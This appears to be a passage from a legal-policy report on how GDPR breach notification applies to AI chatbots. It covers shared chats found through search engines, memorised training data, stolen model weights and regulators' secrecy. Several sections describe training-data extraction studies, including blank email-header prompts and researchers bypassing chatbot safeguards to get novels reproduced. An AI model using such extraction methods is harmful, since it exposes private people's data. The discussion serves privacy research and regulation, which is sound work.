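In the summer of 2025, people found other users' ChatGPT conversations through Google. The users who had shared these conversations had ticked a box that let search engines find them, as Malwarebytes' *OpenAI kills "short-lived experiment" where ChatGPT chats could be found on Google* (2025) explains. Morris's *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google* (2025) reports that OpenAI removed the option after a growing number of privacy complaints. OpenAI acknowledged that the feature had made it too easy to share things by accident.

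The conversations could contain very sensitive personal data, but the user had authorised their disclosure by ticking the box. The software had carried out that choice, and OpenAI had not lost control of the data. It is therefore hard to call this a personal-data breach, even if some users regretted it.

Other chatbots gave users less warning. Fortune (2025) reported that the share function of xAI's Grok had no notice that conversations could become public. Meta's AI app published shared chats in a public feed without many users realising. In July 2026, users of Anthropic's Claude discovered that Google could find shared conversations and "artifacts" (documents and small apps made with Claude). Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026) said that most users probably did not expect this.

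Someone who sends a link to one friend hasn't knowingly agreed to show it to everyone, so from that user's point of view the disclosure is unauthorised. But Article 4(12) also requires a breach of security, and there may not be one if the share button worked as its developer designed it.

The developer's intention could determine whether exposing personal data counts as a breach. If a developer means to hide shared pages from search engines and a faulty update removes the instruction that hides them, it has disclosed personal data by accident and has a breach to assess. If it meant the pages to be public but explained this badly, the failure lies in the product's design and in what it told users. Article 25 of the GDPR requires companies to design their products so that, by default, personal data do not become accessible to an indefinite number of people without the individual's intervention.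 A developer could break this rule without having a breach to notify.

As a result, two developers could expose the same conversations to the same strangers, and only the one that made a coding error would have to report it. In the cases from 2025 and 2026, users and journalists drew public attention to the problem, and there is no known breach notification.

Shared conversations can also include data about people who didn't agree to the sharing. If a user shares a chat about a colleague's divorce, the colleague's data become public too. The colleague may have a complaint against the user or the developer, but there was no security failure if the share button worked as intended.

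### Unlawful training and false statements

A company can break the GDPR on a large scale without having a breach. If a developer trains a model on personal data without a legal basis, it uses the data deliberately and for its own purposes, but nobody has broken in, and the developer hasn't lost the data or sent it to the wrong person. The Garante imposed €9 million of its fine on OpenAI mainly for problems with its legal basis and privacy information, none of which came to light through a breach notification. Whether a breach occurs if the trained model later reveals that data is a separate question.

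A chatbot can make a false statement about someone without causing a personal-data breach. Suppose it tells a user that a local councillor has a conviction for fraud, when she has none. This could damage her career, and it may violate the GDPR's principle that personal data must be accurate. But there has been no loss of integrity, because the model produced a new statement while the developer's security worked normally, and no stored record about the councillor changed. If an agent mistakenly wrote the same false conviction into the council's personnel file, it would have altered existing personal data, and the council would have a breach to assess.

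Regulators have to find these problems in other ways, such as through complaints, investigations and regular contact with companies. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), which covers the authority's supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025, discusses legal basis, transparency, the right to object and children's data. A company could handle all of these badly for years without recording a personal-data breach.

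### The incidents compared

The table shows how the legal test applies to the main documented incidents. The risk levels are estimates based on what the companies, researchers and regulators have made public.

| Incident | Personal data involved | Who was the controller | Breach and likely risk | Known notification | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's open database, January 2025 | Chat histories | DeepSeek | Breach; high risk for some users | None | Wiz announced it |
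| Attack on Mixpanel, November 2025 | Names, email addresses and approximate locations of OpenAI users | OpenAI | Breach; risk | None | OpenAI published a post |
| Patients' data in a chatbot, Netherlands, 2024 | Medical data | The medical practice | Breach; high risk | Yes, to the Dutch authority | The authority issued a warning |
| Attack with an AI agent, Spain, 2026 | Altered personal data, and invoices | The attacked organisation | Breach; at least a risk | Yes, to the AEPD | The AEPD announced it |
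| Intrusion at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Unclear in July 2026 | Hugging Face, for its own users' data | Breach if personal data were involved; risk unclear | None, but it told law enforcement | Hugging Face and OpenAI published posts |
| EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot | No known leak of real users' data | Normally the business using the assistant | Near miss | None | Researchers and Microsoft disclosed it |
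| Shared chatbot conversations in Google, 2025 and 2026 | Whatever users had typed | The chatbot's developer, for personal accounts | Probably no breach if the feature worked as designed | None | Users and journalists found them |

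## Is it a breach when a model reveals training data or its weights are stolen?

A chatbot company keeps personal data in databases and chat logs, but its AI models may contain personal data too, because language models can reproduce parts of their training text. If the file that holds a model counts as personal data under the GDPR, a developer has a personal-data breach when an intruder copies it. Otherwise, the GDPR may not require the developer to report the theft of its most valuable asset. European regulators have disagreed about whether model files count as personal data. The paper *Beyond Disclosure* (November 2026) finds that data-protection laws still don't directly specify how to classify information held inside a model.

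### How a model can memorise text

A language model consists mainly of billions of numbers called weights, which determine how it responds to a prompt. Anyone who has the weights and knows the model's structure can run it on their own computers without the developer's permission or safeguards.

Before training, software splits text into short pieces called tokens. The model predicts the next token in a passage, and the software adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. Over a huge amount of text, this mostly teaches the model general patterns, such as that a surname often follows a first name. But if sixty online directories list the same plumber's name and phone number, the software makes much the same adjustment sixty times, and the model may learn to predict the phone number's digits in order whenever it sees the plumber's name.

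The model has memorised the number, even though nobody could find it by searching the file. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines memorisation as the encoding of specific training data in a model's weights. The term often also implies that someone can extract the data word for word, or nearly so. Models memorise only part of their training data, with estimates ranging from 0.1 to 10 per cent, according to *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (Nolte, Finck and Meding, 2025). Larger models memorise more, and any model is more likely to memorise text that appears often in its training data.

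### What researchers have extracted

Researchers were recovering training data before chatbots existed. Veale, Binns and Edwards (2018), in *Algorithms that remember*, describe an attack that reconstructed faces from a face-recognition system's training data. Skilled workers could use the reconstructions to pick the right person out of a line-up with 95 per cent accuracy. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that early work on language models then extracted hundreds of exact passages, some of them rare and sensitive, using only queries.

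In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) measured how often models repeat real contact details. They used Pythia, a family of models whose training data are public, and checked by hand 483 email addresses, phone numbers and internet (IP) addresses from those data. They gave each model up to 80 tokens of the text before each item and counted how often it continued with exactly the right characters.

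| What the model had to reproduce | Smallest model (160 million weights) | Largest model tested (6.9 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 2.3% | 19.6% |
| IP addresses | 4.7% | 14.2% |
| Phone numbers without a country code | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| Phone numbers with the +1 country code | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| All 483 items | 2.7% | 13.6% |

The largest model's results for phone numbers come from only about six correct answers, so the email figure is much firmer.

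A correct answer doesn't prove that a model has memorised anything. If the prompt contains a person's name and employer, a model may guess the email address from the usual firstname.surname pattern. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested this explanation in 32 languages. Their largest model completed 1.08 per cent of email addresses and 0.23 per cent of phone numbers. In the successful cases, the prompt already revealed most of the answer, for example by including a fax number that differed from the phone number by a digit or two. The success rate fell to almost zero when they counted only prompts with few such hints.

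Hints in the prompt can't explain every result. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes a test that prompted GPT-J-6B 5,000 times with a blank email header, which contained no name or company. On average over three runs, the replies included 374 different email addresses from the Enron emails in the model's training data. The model may have produced some by combining common names with a company's usual address format, but it is unlikely to have produced them all that way.

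These experiments used fairly small models, none of them a current commercial chatbot. Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025 by asking them to continue well-known books. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3 per cent, although the researchers had not tried to bypass their safeguards. The other two models complied only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards. Most of the experiments with eleven copyrighted books recovered no more than 10 per cent of the text. Famous novels are also an easy case because so many copies and quotations of them exist. The study shows that a commercial chatbot's safeguards can fail to stop it reproducing memorised text, but it is weak evidence about whether a chatbot would reveal a private person's phone number that appeared online once.

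### The EDPB's test for an anonymous model

In September 2024 the Irish DPC asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data could itself be personal data, a question on which national authorities had no common position. The EDPB answered that December in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), concluding that such models are not always anonymous and that authorities must assess each one. It reasoned that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's weights in mathematical form, and that the form doesn't matter if someone can extract the information.

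The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if, for every person whose data was used in training, there is an "insignificant" likelihood that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, deliberately or by accident. As elsewhere in the GDPR, this test covers only means that the developer or someone else is reasonably likely to use. Some models can never be anonymous, such as one that a developer has tuned on recordings of a person's voice to imitate it.

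A developer can't easily pass this test by citing averages, because a model fails if even one person's data are reasonably easy to extract. Luo and colleagues' near-zero success rate suggests only that most people's contact details are safe. GPT-J-6B would probably fail because of the Enron addresses alone.

The EDPB also tells authorities to consider outsiders who gain access to a model in unintended ways, and to examine both direct access and access through a chatbot. A filter that blocks phone numbers in a chatbot's answers may do nothing to stop someone who has the weights from extracting them. The EDPB accepts that an internal model, open only to employees, may need less testing than a public one. A developer could therefore have good grounds to call a model anonymous while it is on a secure server, but lose those grounds when an intruder copies it.

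The developer has to document why it considers a model anonymous. If the documents don't convince the authority that the developer's measures work, the authority may find that the developer has failed to show compliance with the GDPR. The DPC asked the EDPB about anonymity and the legal basis for using data, not about breach notification, so the consequences for stolen weights have to be inferred from the EDPB's answers.

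### The argument that models store no personal data

Five months earlier, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection, the data-protection authority of the German city-state, had reached the opposite conclusion. Its discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that a language model stores no personal data, although its answers may contain such data, and that data-protection law therefore does not apply to keeping a model on a server.

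The Commissioner argues that a model's weights record how tokens, or pieces of words, tend to follow one another, which is a fact about language and not about any particular person. A model handles the name "Mia Müller", for example, as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and "Mü" can also lead to "he", which makes *Mühe*, the German word for effort. The EU Court of Justice has treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data, but each of those points to a particular person or to something that person owns. Denmark's authority made a similar argument in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report that contains only aggregated results.

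Nolte and colleagues reply that the format of information is irrelevant under the GDPR. A digital photograph of a face is also stored as numbers, which software turns into an image. Unlike a statistical report, a model can answer a question about a named person. Its answers are often wrong, but inaccurate information about someone can still be personal data.

They also edited GPT-J-6B so that it gave the US president's surname as Macron instead of Trump, which they take as evidence that the model stores facts about people. This supports their argument less than the extraction studies do. A president's name appears very often in training data, so the experiment shows little about people who are rarely mentioned. They chose a president to avoid exposing someone less well known.

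The Hamburg Commissioner's second argument is that extracting training data usually takes a targeted attack, which needs expertise and may be a crime under German law. Under the Court's case law, information is personal data only if someone could identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort. In 2023, researchers reported extracting training data from ChatGPT for about $200. The Commissioner objected that this sum paid only for 25 million queries, not for the researchers' time or for checking the results against nine terabytes of text.

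Later research has weakened this argument with attacks as simple as a blank email header and a plain request to continue a novel. A phone number is also easier to check than a passage of prose, because anyone can dial it. Ignoring unlawful means would exclude intruders who steal weights, although they are the people most likely to attempt an extraction. The EDPB avoids this problem by including unintended third parties if it is reasonable to think they could gain access.

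Scholars are divided as well. Nolte and colleagues list Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019) and Leiser and Dechesne (2020) among those who argue that models in general are not personal data. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, takes a position close to the EDPB's, arguing that a fact a model has learned about an identifiable person is personal data if someone could recover it by reasonably likely means. The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) takes a middle position. It holds that the prompt is what identifies a person, so a model's status depends on whether anyone is reasonably likely to use such a prompt in a given application.

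In a similar dispute in copyright law, *GEMA v OpenAI*, a German court held that text memorised in a model can be an infringing copy even before the model outputs it. The court rejected the idea that a work is no longer in a model once training has turned it into numbers, though it did not interpret the GDPR. The ruling was under appeal in January 2026, according to Ahmed and colleagues.

The EDPB's view is more persuasive because it depends on what people can extract from a particular model rather than on a general theory of how models work. It also carries more authority, because national regulators are expected to take "utmost account" of the opinion, whereas the Hamburg authority presented its paper as a contribution to the debate.

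### Personal data for one holder but not for another

Information can be personal data for the company that holds it and anonymous for someone else. The EU Court of Justice confirmed this on 4 September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*, a case about a failed Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks, had invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It replaced their identifying details and sent some comments to the auditing firm Deloitte. It had not told them it would share their comments, and several complained.

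According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025), data of this kind are not personal data in all cases and for every person. A comment might not be personal data in Deloitte's hands if Deloitte could not work out who had written it. But the Board's duty to inform people depended on whether the Board itself could identify them when it collected the comments, not on whether Deloitte could.

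The judgment concerned a duty other than breach notification, under the data-protection rules for EU institutions. Its reasoning could support either side in a dispute over stolen weights. A developer could argue that the weights are anonymous to an intruder who has no copy of the training data and can't tell a real phone number from an invented one. A regulator could answer that notification, like the Board's duty, is an obligation of the controller, so the controller's knowledge should count. The developer normally has the training data and can check which numbers are real. The regulator's argument seems stronger, because the GDPR already has the company consider what an intruder can do when it assesses the risk. The developer's argument also fails if the model prints a name beside the number, since the intruder then needs no other information to identify the person.

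In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data so that the same data could be personal for one holder but not for another. In a joint opinion in February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected that this would narrow the definition significantly and go further than the Court had, according to LexisNexis' *EDPB and EDPS publish joint opinion opposing Digital Omnibus personal data changes*. A leaked Council draft dated 20 February dropped the new definition, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) says the compromise text of 21 May also left it out. White reported that the Council then kept the existing definition in the negotiating position it agreed in October.

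Keeping the current definition of personal data would not undo *EDPS v SRB*. In comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), France welcomed keeping the definition as the Court interprets it in its most recent case law. A developer can therefore rely on the judgment whether or not the definition changes, although the Commission's wording might have given the developer a stronger argument.

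### A chatbot prints a real phone number

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the phone number of a former neighbour, and it prints her private mobile number.

Chatbots have given out private phone numbers. In June 2025, Meta's assistant on WhatsApp gave a user a private individual's number instead of a train company's, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025). Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* reports that a Spanish engineer received at least eight calls or messages in three months from people trying to reach pharmacies and other businesses.

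A phone number that a chatbot reveals may have come from somewhere other than the model's weights. In 2026, a Gizmodo reporter asked ChatGPT for their own number, and it gave one they had used for many years. The source appeared to be a PDF of a freedom-of-information request. A chatbot can also make up a number that happens to belong to someone. The developer would have to find the cause before it could describe the incident accurately to a regulator.

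The dispute over weights matters little here, because the neighbour's number is personal data once the chatbot has printed it beside her name. The EDPB and the Hamburg authority agree that an answer can contain personal data. VISCHER's approach leads to the same result, because people are likely to ask for a named person's number in ordinary use of a chatbot.

Whether this is a personal-data breach depends more on whether there was a breach of security than on whether the model holds the data. The EDPB's view implies that a number held in the weights has reached someone who should not have it, while the Hamburg authority's view implies that the model held no number and composed a new answer. There could still be a breach under the Hamburg view, because the GDPR's definition covers data that a company has "transmitted, stored or otherwise processed", and producing an answer is a form of processing.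 The Hamburg authority also advises organisations to use filters against the extraction of personal data.

If a chatbot reveals a private phone number, there is a good case that a breach occurred if the developer's filter for such numbers failed or the user had to trick the chatbot into ignoring its safeguards. If the developer had never tried to block such answers, it could argue that the chatbot worked as designed and that there was no breach, as with the share buttons that exposed users' conversations.

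The risk depends on her circumstances. Unwanted calls are a nuisance for most people, but the disclosure could be dangerous if she is hiding from a violent former partner. It adds very little risk if she already advertises the number on her own website.

The developer could easily notify her, since the leaked information is her phone number. But it would first have to learn of the incident, probably from her or the user. It would also have difficulty finding other people in the same position, because it can't test the chatbot with every name in the training data and every possible wording.

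### An intruder copies the weights

Suppose instead that an intruder breaks into a developer's servers and copies only a model's weights. This is clearly a breach of security, but whether it is a personal-data breach depends on what the weights contain.

| Position | Are the weights personal data? | What follows under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| EDPB | Yes, unless the developer can show that extraction is very unlikely for every person | A breach, which the developer must report unless a risk to people is unlikely |
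| Hamburg Commissioner | No | No breach and nothing to report |
| Nolte and colleagues | Yes, if someone could reasonably extract data that identify a person | As under the EDPB's test |
| VISCHER | It depends on the prompts that people are likely to use | A breach if the intruder is likely to use prompts that bring out personal data |

Veale and colleagues think it would probably be a data breach in a similar case, if a company passed a model to someone else without a legal basis and the recipient reconstructed the training data. They regard copying a model through its query interface, without a further loss of confidentiality, as mainly a matter of intellectual property. A developer could use this to argue that it has nothing to report until someone extracts data from a stolen copy. That would defeat much of the purpose of notification, since the developer can't see what an intruder does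 on a private computer. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the GDPR's definition of a breach, which includes unauthorised access and doesn't require anyone to have read the data. A hospital, for example, doesn't wait to act on the theft of a laptop full of patients' records until it has proof that the thief opened them.

Even on the EDPB's view, the developer might not have to notify anyone. If it trained the model only on public web pages, it could argue that a thief would find the same phone numbers faster with a search engine. This is reasonable for a number that is still online, but not for one that its owner has since had removed, because the stolen model may still be able to produce it. If the developer also trained the model on users' private conversations, the risk is higher because a search engine wouldn't find them. The intruder can also query the copy without limits, filters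 or monitoring. If the weights were strongly encrypted and the intruder doesn't have the key, the developer may only need to record the breach in its register.

The developer would struggle to say whose data the intruder took. Subramani and colleagues estimate that the Pile, the public dataset behind the Pythia models, contains about 12.6 million email addresses, counting repeats. The developer could search its training data for such addresses, but it would not learn from this which ones the model had memorised. Nolte and colleagues note that nobody can extract all the personal data in a model. Article 33 requires the developer to give the number of people affected only "where possible", so it could tell the regulator that it doesn't know.

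Warning the people affected, if the risk were high, would be even harder. Veale and colleagues point out that whoever holds a model is unlikely to have contact details for the people in its training data, and that the GDPR doesn't require a company to collect such details just to comply with it. An old email address in the training data may no longer work or belong to someone else. The developer would probably have to make a public announcement, which could tell readers only that the stolen model might contain information about them.

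A developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download exposes the same information to many more people. Because the developer authorised the disclosure, it has no breach of security to report, although on Nolte and colleagues' view it needs a legal basis for sharing the personal data in the model. Under the GDPR, a developer might therefore have to report the theft of a model but not its decision to publish the same model.

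A developer that follows the Hamburg paper would not file a GDPR notification for the theft itself, though AI safety laws might require a report. One that follows the EDPB would have to assess the risk, and might then notify the DPC of a breach affecting an unknown number of unidentified people. The EU's proposed high-risk threshold would make that notification less likely.

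## Who sees a notification after it is filed?

Suppose the chatbot developer whose faulty cache showed 3,000 conversations to strangers has notified the Irish DPC. The DPC receives about eighteen notifications a day on average, half of them about letters or emails sent to the wrong person. Its staff assess the developer's notification, may ask questions, and will probably close the file before the end of the year. Unless the DPC opens an inquiry or the developer discloses the breach, people outside the regulator may never learn of it.

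### Secrecy at the Irish authority

Article 54(2) of the GDPR binds the members and staff of every supervisory authority to professional secrecy, as detailed in EU and national law. They may not reveal confidential information they learn through their work, even after they leave. The GDPR doesn't create a public register of notifications, so the public can't look up whether a particular company has filed one.

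In Ireland, section 26 of the Data Protection Act makes it an offence for DPC staff and contractors to disclose confidential information without authority, according to Revised Acts' *Data Protection Act 2018*, a consolidated text of the law. Confidential information includes any document or class of documents that the DPC declares confidential. The DPC can also authorise disclosure, so it has considerable say over how secret notifications are.

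Under section 26A, which Ireland added in July 2023, the DPC can also order outsiders in writing to keep confidential the information it gives them during an inquiry, a complaint or an audit. The privacy campaign group noyb objects in *Ireland makes questionable GDPR cases 'confidential'* that this lets the DPC criminalise anyone who shares information about pending cases. The text in Revised Acts is somewhat narrower, because the DPC must identify the information and give one of three reasons, such as commercial sensitivity. The section covers information that the DPC supplies, so it doesn't appear to stop a developer from publishing its own notification.

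### When authorities share a notification with each other

If a breach affects people in several member states, Article 60 requires the lead authority to send relevant information to the other authorities concerned without delay, but doesn't explicitly require it to forward every notification. Another authority can ask for the details under Article 61, which gives the lead authority up to a month to answer. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 1,015 such requests from other European regulators in 2025, on all subjects.

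An authority can only ask about a breach it has heard of. In March 2023 the Garante learned of the ChatGPT breach from the press, while the DPC already had OpenAI's notification.

Regulators in other countries also send information about AI companies to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). The privacy group noyb filed a complaint in Norway because ChatGPT had falsely accused a user of murdering two of his children, and by June 2025 the DPC had become the lead authority for the case. The DPC can therefore compare what OpenAI reports with what users in other countries complain about. All of these exchanges stay between officials bound by professional secrecy.

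### What the DPC publishes

The DPC publishes annual totals, some case studies and its decisions in selected inquiries. *Ireland’s Data Protection Commission publishes 2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives a total of 7,781 valid notifications for 2024. The total fell 16 per cent to 6,521 in 2025, of which 5,692 came under the GDPR and most of the rest under privacy rules for telecoms. Public bodies and banks filed the most.

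The DPC considered 55 per cent of the breaches to be low risk or no risk. Under the EU's proposed high-risk threshold, companies would no longer have to report these.

The DPC's breach statistics have no category for AI. AI does come up elsewhere in the report, for example where the DPC says that many people now use it to write complaints. The DPC would presumably count the 3,000 chatbot conversations as an unauthorised disclosure, the same category as a bank statement sent to the wrong person.

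No European authority is known to publish a regular count of AI-related breaches. The Dutch authority came closest in 2025, when it said it had recorded dozens involving chatbots. The UK's data-protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office, said in reply to a freedom-of-information request that it had searched breach notifications from government departments and found none in which someone had put personal data into an AI chatbot (ICO, 2025). The search left out hospitals, councils and companies, and the office usually keeps such records for only two years after it closes a case.

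### How many notifications lead to an investigation

By the end of 2025 the DPC had finished assessing 85 per cent of the year's notifications. It announced three new inquiries that year and links only one of them to a breach notification. That inquiry concerns children's medical files at a Dublin hospital, and in that case the DPC had also received reports from whistleblowers and made an unannounced inspection. The inquiry closest to AI development, which the DPC opened on its own initiative, concerns X's use of public posts to train its Grok models.

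The Data Protection Commission doesn't say what share of notifications leads to an inquiry, but its figures give a rough upper limit. It had 87 inquiries open at the end of 2025. If each had begun with a different notification from that year, the share would be 1.3 per cent. The true share must be far lower, because many of these inquiries are years old or began with a complaint.

The few inquiries that reach a decision can reveal a lot. In December 2025 the DPC fined the University of Limerick €98,000 after the university had reported twelve breaches. In six of them, attackers used fraudulent emails to get into staff accounts. Some attackers then set up rules that diverted messages containing chosen keywords to a folder of their own. Another university could use that information to check its own accounts.

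However, the university had reported the breaches between November 2018 and January 2020, so the decision came almost six years after the last report. After a similar delay, an AI developer would probably have replaced both the faulty software and the model it served.

Other authorities vary in how much they publish. France's authority, the CNIL, uses the government's open-data site, data.gouv.fr, to publish a data set of the notifications it receives. Luxembourg's law prohibits its authority from commenting on individual cases or publishing details of its decisions. Some authorities keep even their fines confidential, according to the law firm DLA Piper's annual *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026).

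### The count for Europe

DLA Piper also provides the closest figure to a Europe-wide total. It estimates that organisations in the European Economic Area and the UK filed an average of 443 notifications a day in the year to 27 January 2026, or about 162,000 over the year. The daily average was up 22 per cent from 363. The EDPB has started a project to make national statistics comparable, but each authority still counts in its own way.

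The law firm collected figures from the authorities. Where these covered only part of the year, it extended the daily average to the rest. Counts for individual countries show how rough the results are. The Italian count comes from ADVANT Nctm's *2024 Annual Report of the Italian Data Protection Authority to Parliament* (2025) and the French one from Digital Watch's *CNIL reports record complaints and data breaches*. The Swedish count comes from GRC Report's *Sweden Reports Record Personal Data Breaches in 2025 as IMY Links Surge* and the Spanish one from Linklaters' *Spain’s 2025 data breach landscape*.

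| Country | DLA Piper's estimate, year to 27 January 2026 | Estimate per 100,000 people | Notifications the authority received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 5,906 | 112.9 | 5,692 under the GDPR (2025) |
| Sweden | 8,765 | 82.8 | 12,276 (2025) |
| France | 9,335 | 13.7 | 6,167 (2025) |
| Spain | 3,033 | 6.4 | 2,765 (2025) |
| Italy | 2,465 | 4.0 | 2,204 (2024) |

The estimate for France is about 50 per cent too high, and the one for Sweden is almost 30 per cent too low. Swedish notifications rose by nearly 90 per cent in 2025, after attacks on service providers that held data for many organisations. One attack on a provider can produce hundreds of notifications from its customers, so the number of notifications can exaggerate the number of separate failures.

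### Freedom-of-information requests

Irish freedom-of-information law covers the DPC only for records about its general administration, such as staffing, pay and accounts. The Office of the Information Commissioner, which hears Irish freedom-of-information appeals and is unconnected to the UK's ICO, applied this limit strictly in *Mr Z & Data Protection Commission* (2026). A man who had waited since June 2020 for the DPC to decide his data-protection appeal asked for the reasons for the delay, arguing that managing cases was part of general administration. The investigator disagreed because handling such appeals is one of the DPC's core functions. Receiving breach notifications is also a core function, so a request for OpenAI's notification of March 2023 would almost certainly fail.

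The UK is more open about notifications. It kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, so a developer whose breach affects British users may have to notify the ICO as well as the DPC. The ICO's *Personal data breach cases* are public data sets naming organisations that have reported a breach. Each entry also gives the sector, the date the ICO finished its work, the outcome and a reference number.

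People can use the reference numbers to obtain details from the reports themselves. In September 2025 someone cited three of the numbers and asked what the organisations had written in the "what happened" box of the notification form. The reply, ICO (2025), gave the date and description of all three breaches and withheld nothing the person had asked for. The known cases include no comparable example from an EU authority.

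Broader requests have been less successful. In February 2025 a researcher asked the ICO for the names of the organisations behind a separate set of its statistics on security incidents. The ICO refused, citing a law that makes it a crime for staff to disclose unpublished information about an identifiable business without lawful authority (ICO, 2025). The researcher's promise of confidentiality didn't change the decision, because the ICO treats an answer to one person as disclosure to the public.

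Two requests in February 2026 also had mixed results. The office released some of the information requested in ICO's *IC-479795-P1H7* (2026), which concerned breaches at one company, Mamedica Ltd. It refused the request in ICO's *IC-476905-Y7F3* (2026), which concerned breach reports relating to AI systems in general. These few cases suggest that a researcher should first find a developer's name in the public data sets and then ask about a specific report.

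### How the public finds out anyway

The public often learns of a breach through the people it affects. In November 2025 OpenAI emailed users about the attack on its supplier Mixpanel, and Windows Central's *OpenAI confirms major data breach exposing users' names, email addresses, and more* printed the email. A company that writes to thousands of customers has to expect the message to become public, so it has good reason to publish its own account at the same time. OpenAI did so after the Mixpanel attack, as it had after the ChatGPT breach.

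Such messages can reach very large numbers of people. Linklaters reports that high-risk breaches in Spain in 2025 affected more than 200 million people. That is over four times the country's population, so the total must include people abroad or count some people more than once.

Attackers also reveal breaches. In the Swedish cases, criminals published stolen data, much of it about children, after trying to blackmail the companies that held it. Security researchers and journalists find other breaches, as Wiz did with DeepSeek's open database.

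Organizations do not always warn people about a breach, even when a regulator asks them to. The City of Dublin Education and Training Board, which handles student grants, found malicious software on a web server holding data about about 13,000 applicants. It notified Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), which asked it to warn the applicants. The board declined to do so until December 2020, more than two years after it learned of the breach. The DPC issued its decision in June 2025.

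In a survey by the UK's ICO, 55 per cent of adults said their data had been lost or stolen, and 32 per cent said they had learned about it from the media rather than from the organisation responsible. The second figure doesn't measure how many organisations broke the law, because they need not contact people about every breach. People may also forget an email, or see a news story before it arrives.

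### Why a company might not report

A company that judges a breach unlikely to create a risk can record it only in its own register, but notifying the regulator may lead to an investigation. Permanent TSB, an Irish bank, reported three breaches in May 2022 in which callers had impersonated customers. The DPC opened an inquiry into the security of the bank's call centre and whether it had reported the breaches on time. The DPC was still preparing its decision at the end of 2025.

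Notifying the people affected can lead to compensation claims. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that fear or annoyance can count as damage if the claimant proves it, as DLA Piper explains. Ireland's Supreme Court expects awards for distress alone to be very modest, but small claims from thousands of chatbot users could still add up to a large sum.

Some countries try to make reporting less risky. Section 43(4) of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act bars authorities from using a company's notification to fine that company unless it consents. Authorities may still fine the company based on other evidence, such as a user's complaint. The rule applies to German proceedings, so it is of little use to an AI company that answers to Ireland's DPC. The DPC fined both the Dublin education board and the University of Limerick over breaches they had reported themselves, but it lowered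 the board's fine substantially, to €125,000, because the board accepted the findings, apologised and improved its security.

Not reporting a breach also carries risks, because a regulator can investigate without a notification. In 2025 Germany's federal data-protection commissioner fined a telecoms company €30 million over weak customer authentication, after an investigation that had not begun with one.

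### Evidence of under-reporting

No one can directly count unreported breaches. The strongest indirect evidence of them is the difference between countries' notification rates in DLA Piper's survey. Dutch organisations filed an estimated 224 notifications per 100,000 people, about 55 times the Italian rate. The estimates for some countries are wrong by as much as half, but errors of that size can't explain a 55-fold difference. Dutch organisations are also very unlikely to have 55 times as many breaches per person, so Italian organisations probably fail to report many breaches that Dutch ones would.

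Some of the difference may come from over-reporting in the Netherlands. The DPC found no identifiable risk in some of the breaches reported to it, so careful organisations evidently report breaches that they could legally just record in their own registers. The survey also covers every sector, so it doesn't show how well AI developers in particular comply.

Changes over time are harder to interpret. When notifications in Europe rose only slightly, to 363 a day, DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2025) suggested that organisations were becoming wary of fines and compensation claims. The next year's 22 per cent rise doesn't fit that explanation well, although new cybersecurity laws and more attacks may have outweighed any reluctance to report. Irish notifications fell in 2025, which the DPC says may be because organisations are complying better with the GDPR or because they are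 deciding that more of their breaches fall below the reporting threshold.

Breach registers may provide better evidence. The DPC has begun checking whether organisations keep them properly, and expects to learn about both reported and unreported breaches. If it compares the two, it can see whether companies systematically underestimate risk. No AI developer is known to be among the organisations it is checking.

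### Does secrecy make companies more candid?

The main argument for secrecy is that companies tell a regulator more if they expect it to stay confidential. DAC Beachcroft, a law firm, argues that confidentiality has encouraged organisations to report to the ICO early and openly, even when a breach did not meet the legal threshold. Similarly, under section 26A of Irish law, the DPC can keep information confidential if someone gave it in confidence and disclosure would probably discourage people from supplying more.

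This argument is strongest for voluntary reports. A developer that fixes a flaw like EchoLeak before anyone steals data might tell an authority privately to get advice, but would be less willing to do so if its name then appeared in a public list. The argument is weaker for breaches that companies must report by law, although they still have some freedom in judging the risk and deciding how much to explain.

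The ICO publishes the names of organisations that report breaches, yet British organisations filed an estimated 15.5 notifications per 100,000 people, more than those in France, Spain or Italy. Publication has evidently not stopped companies from reporting. But countries differ in too many ways for this comparison to show whether British companies now report less, or describe breaches more vaguely, than they would if notifications were kept private.

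Keeping notifications from the public also does not address companies' larger fear, which is that the authority receiving the report can investigate and fine them. Germany's restriction on using notifications addresses that fear more directly.

An authority could protect companies and still publish useful information by describing technical causes without naming anyone. A short notice that a caching library was mixing up users' data would help every developer that had installed the library. This would work less well for faults specific to large chatbots, because so few companies develop them that readers could guess which one was involved.

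### What an AI safety institute could obtain

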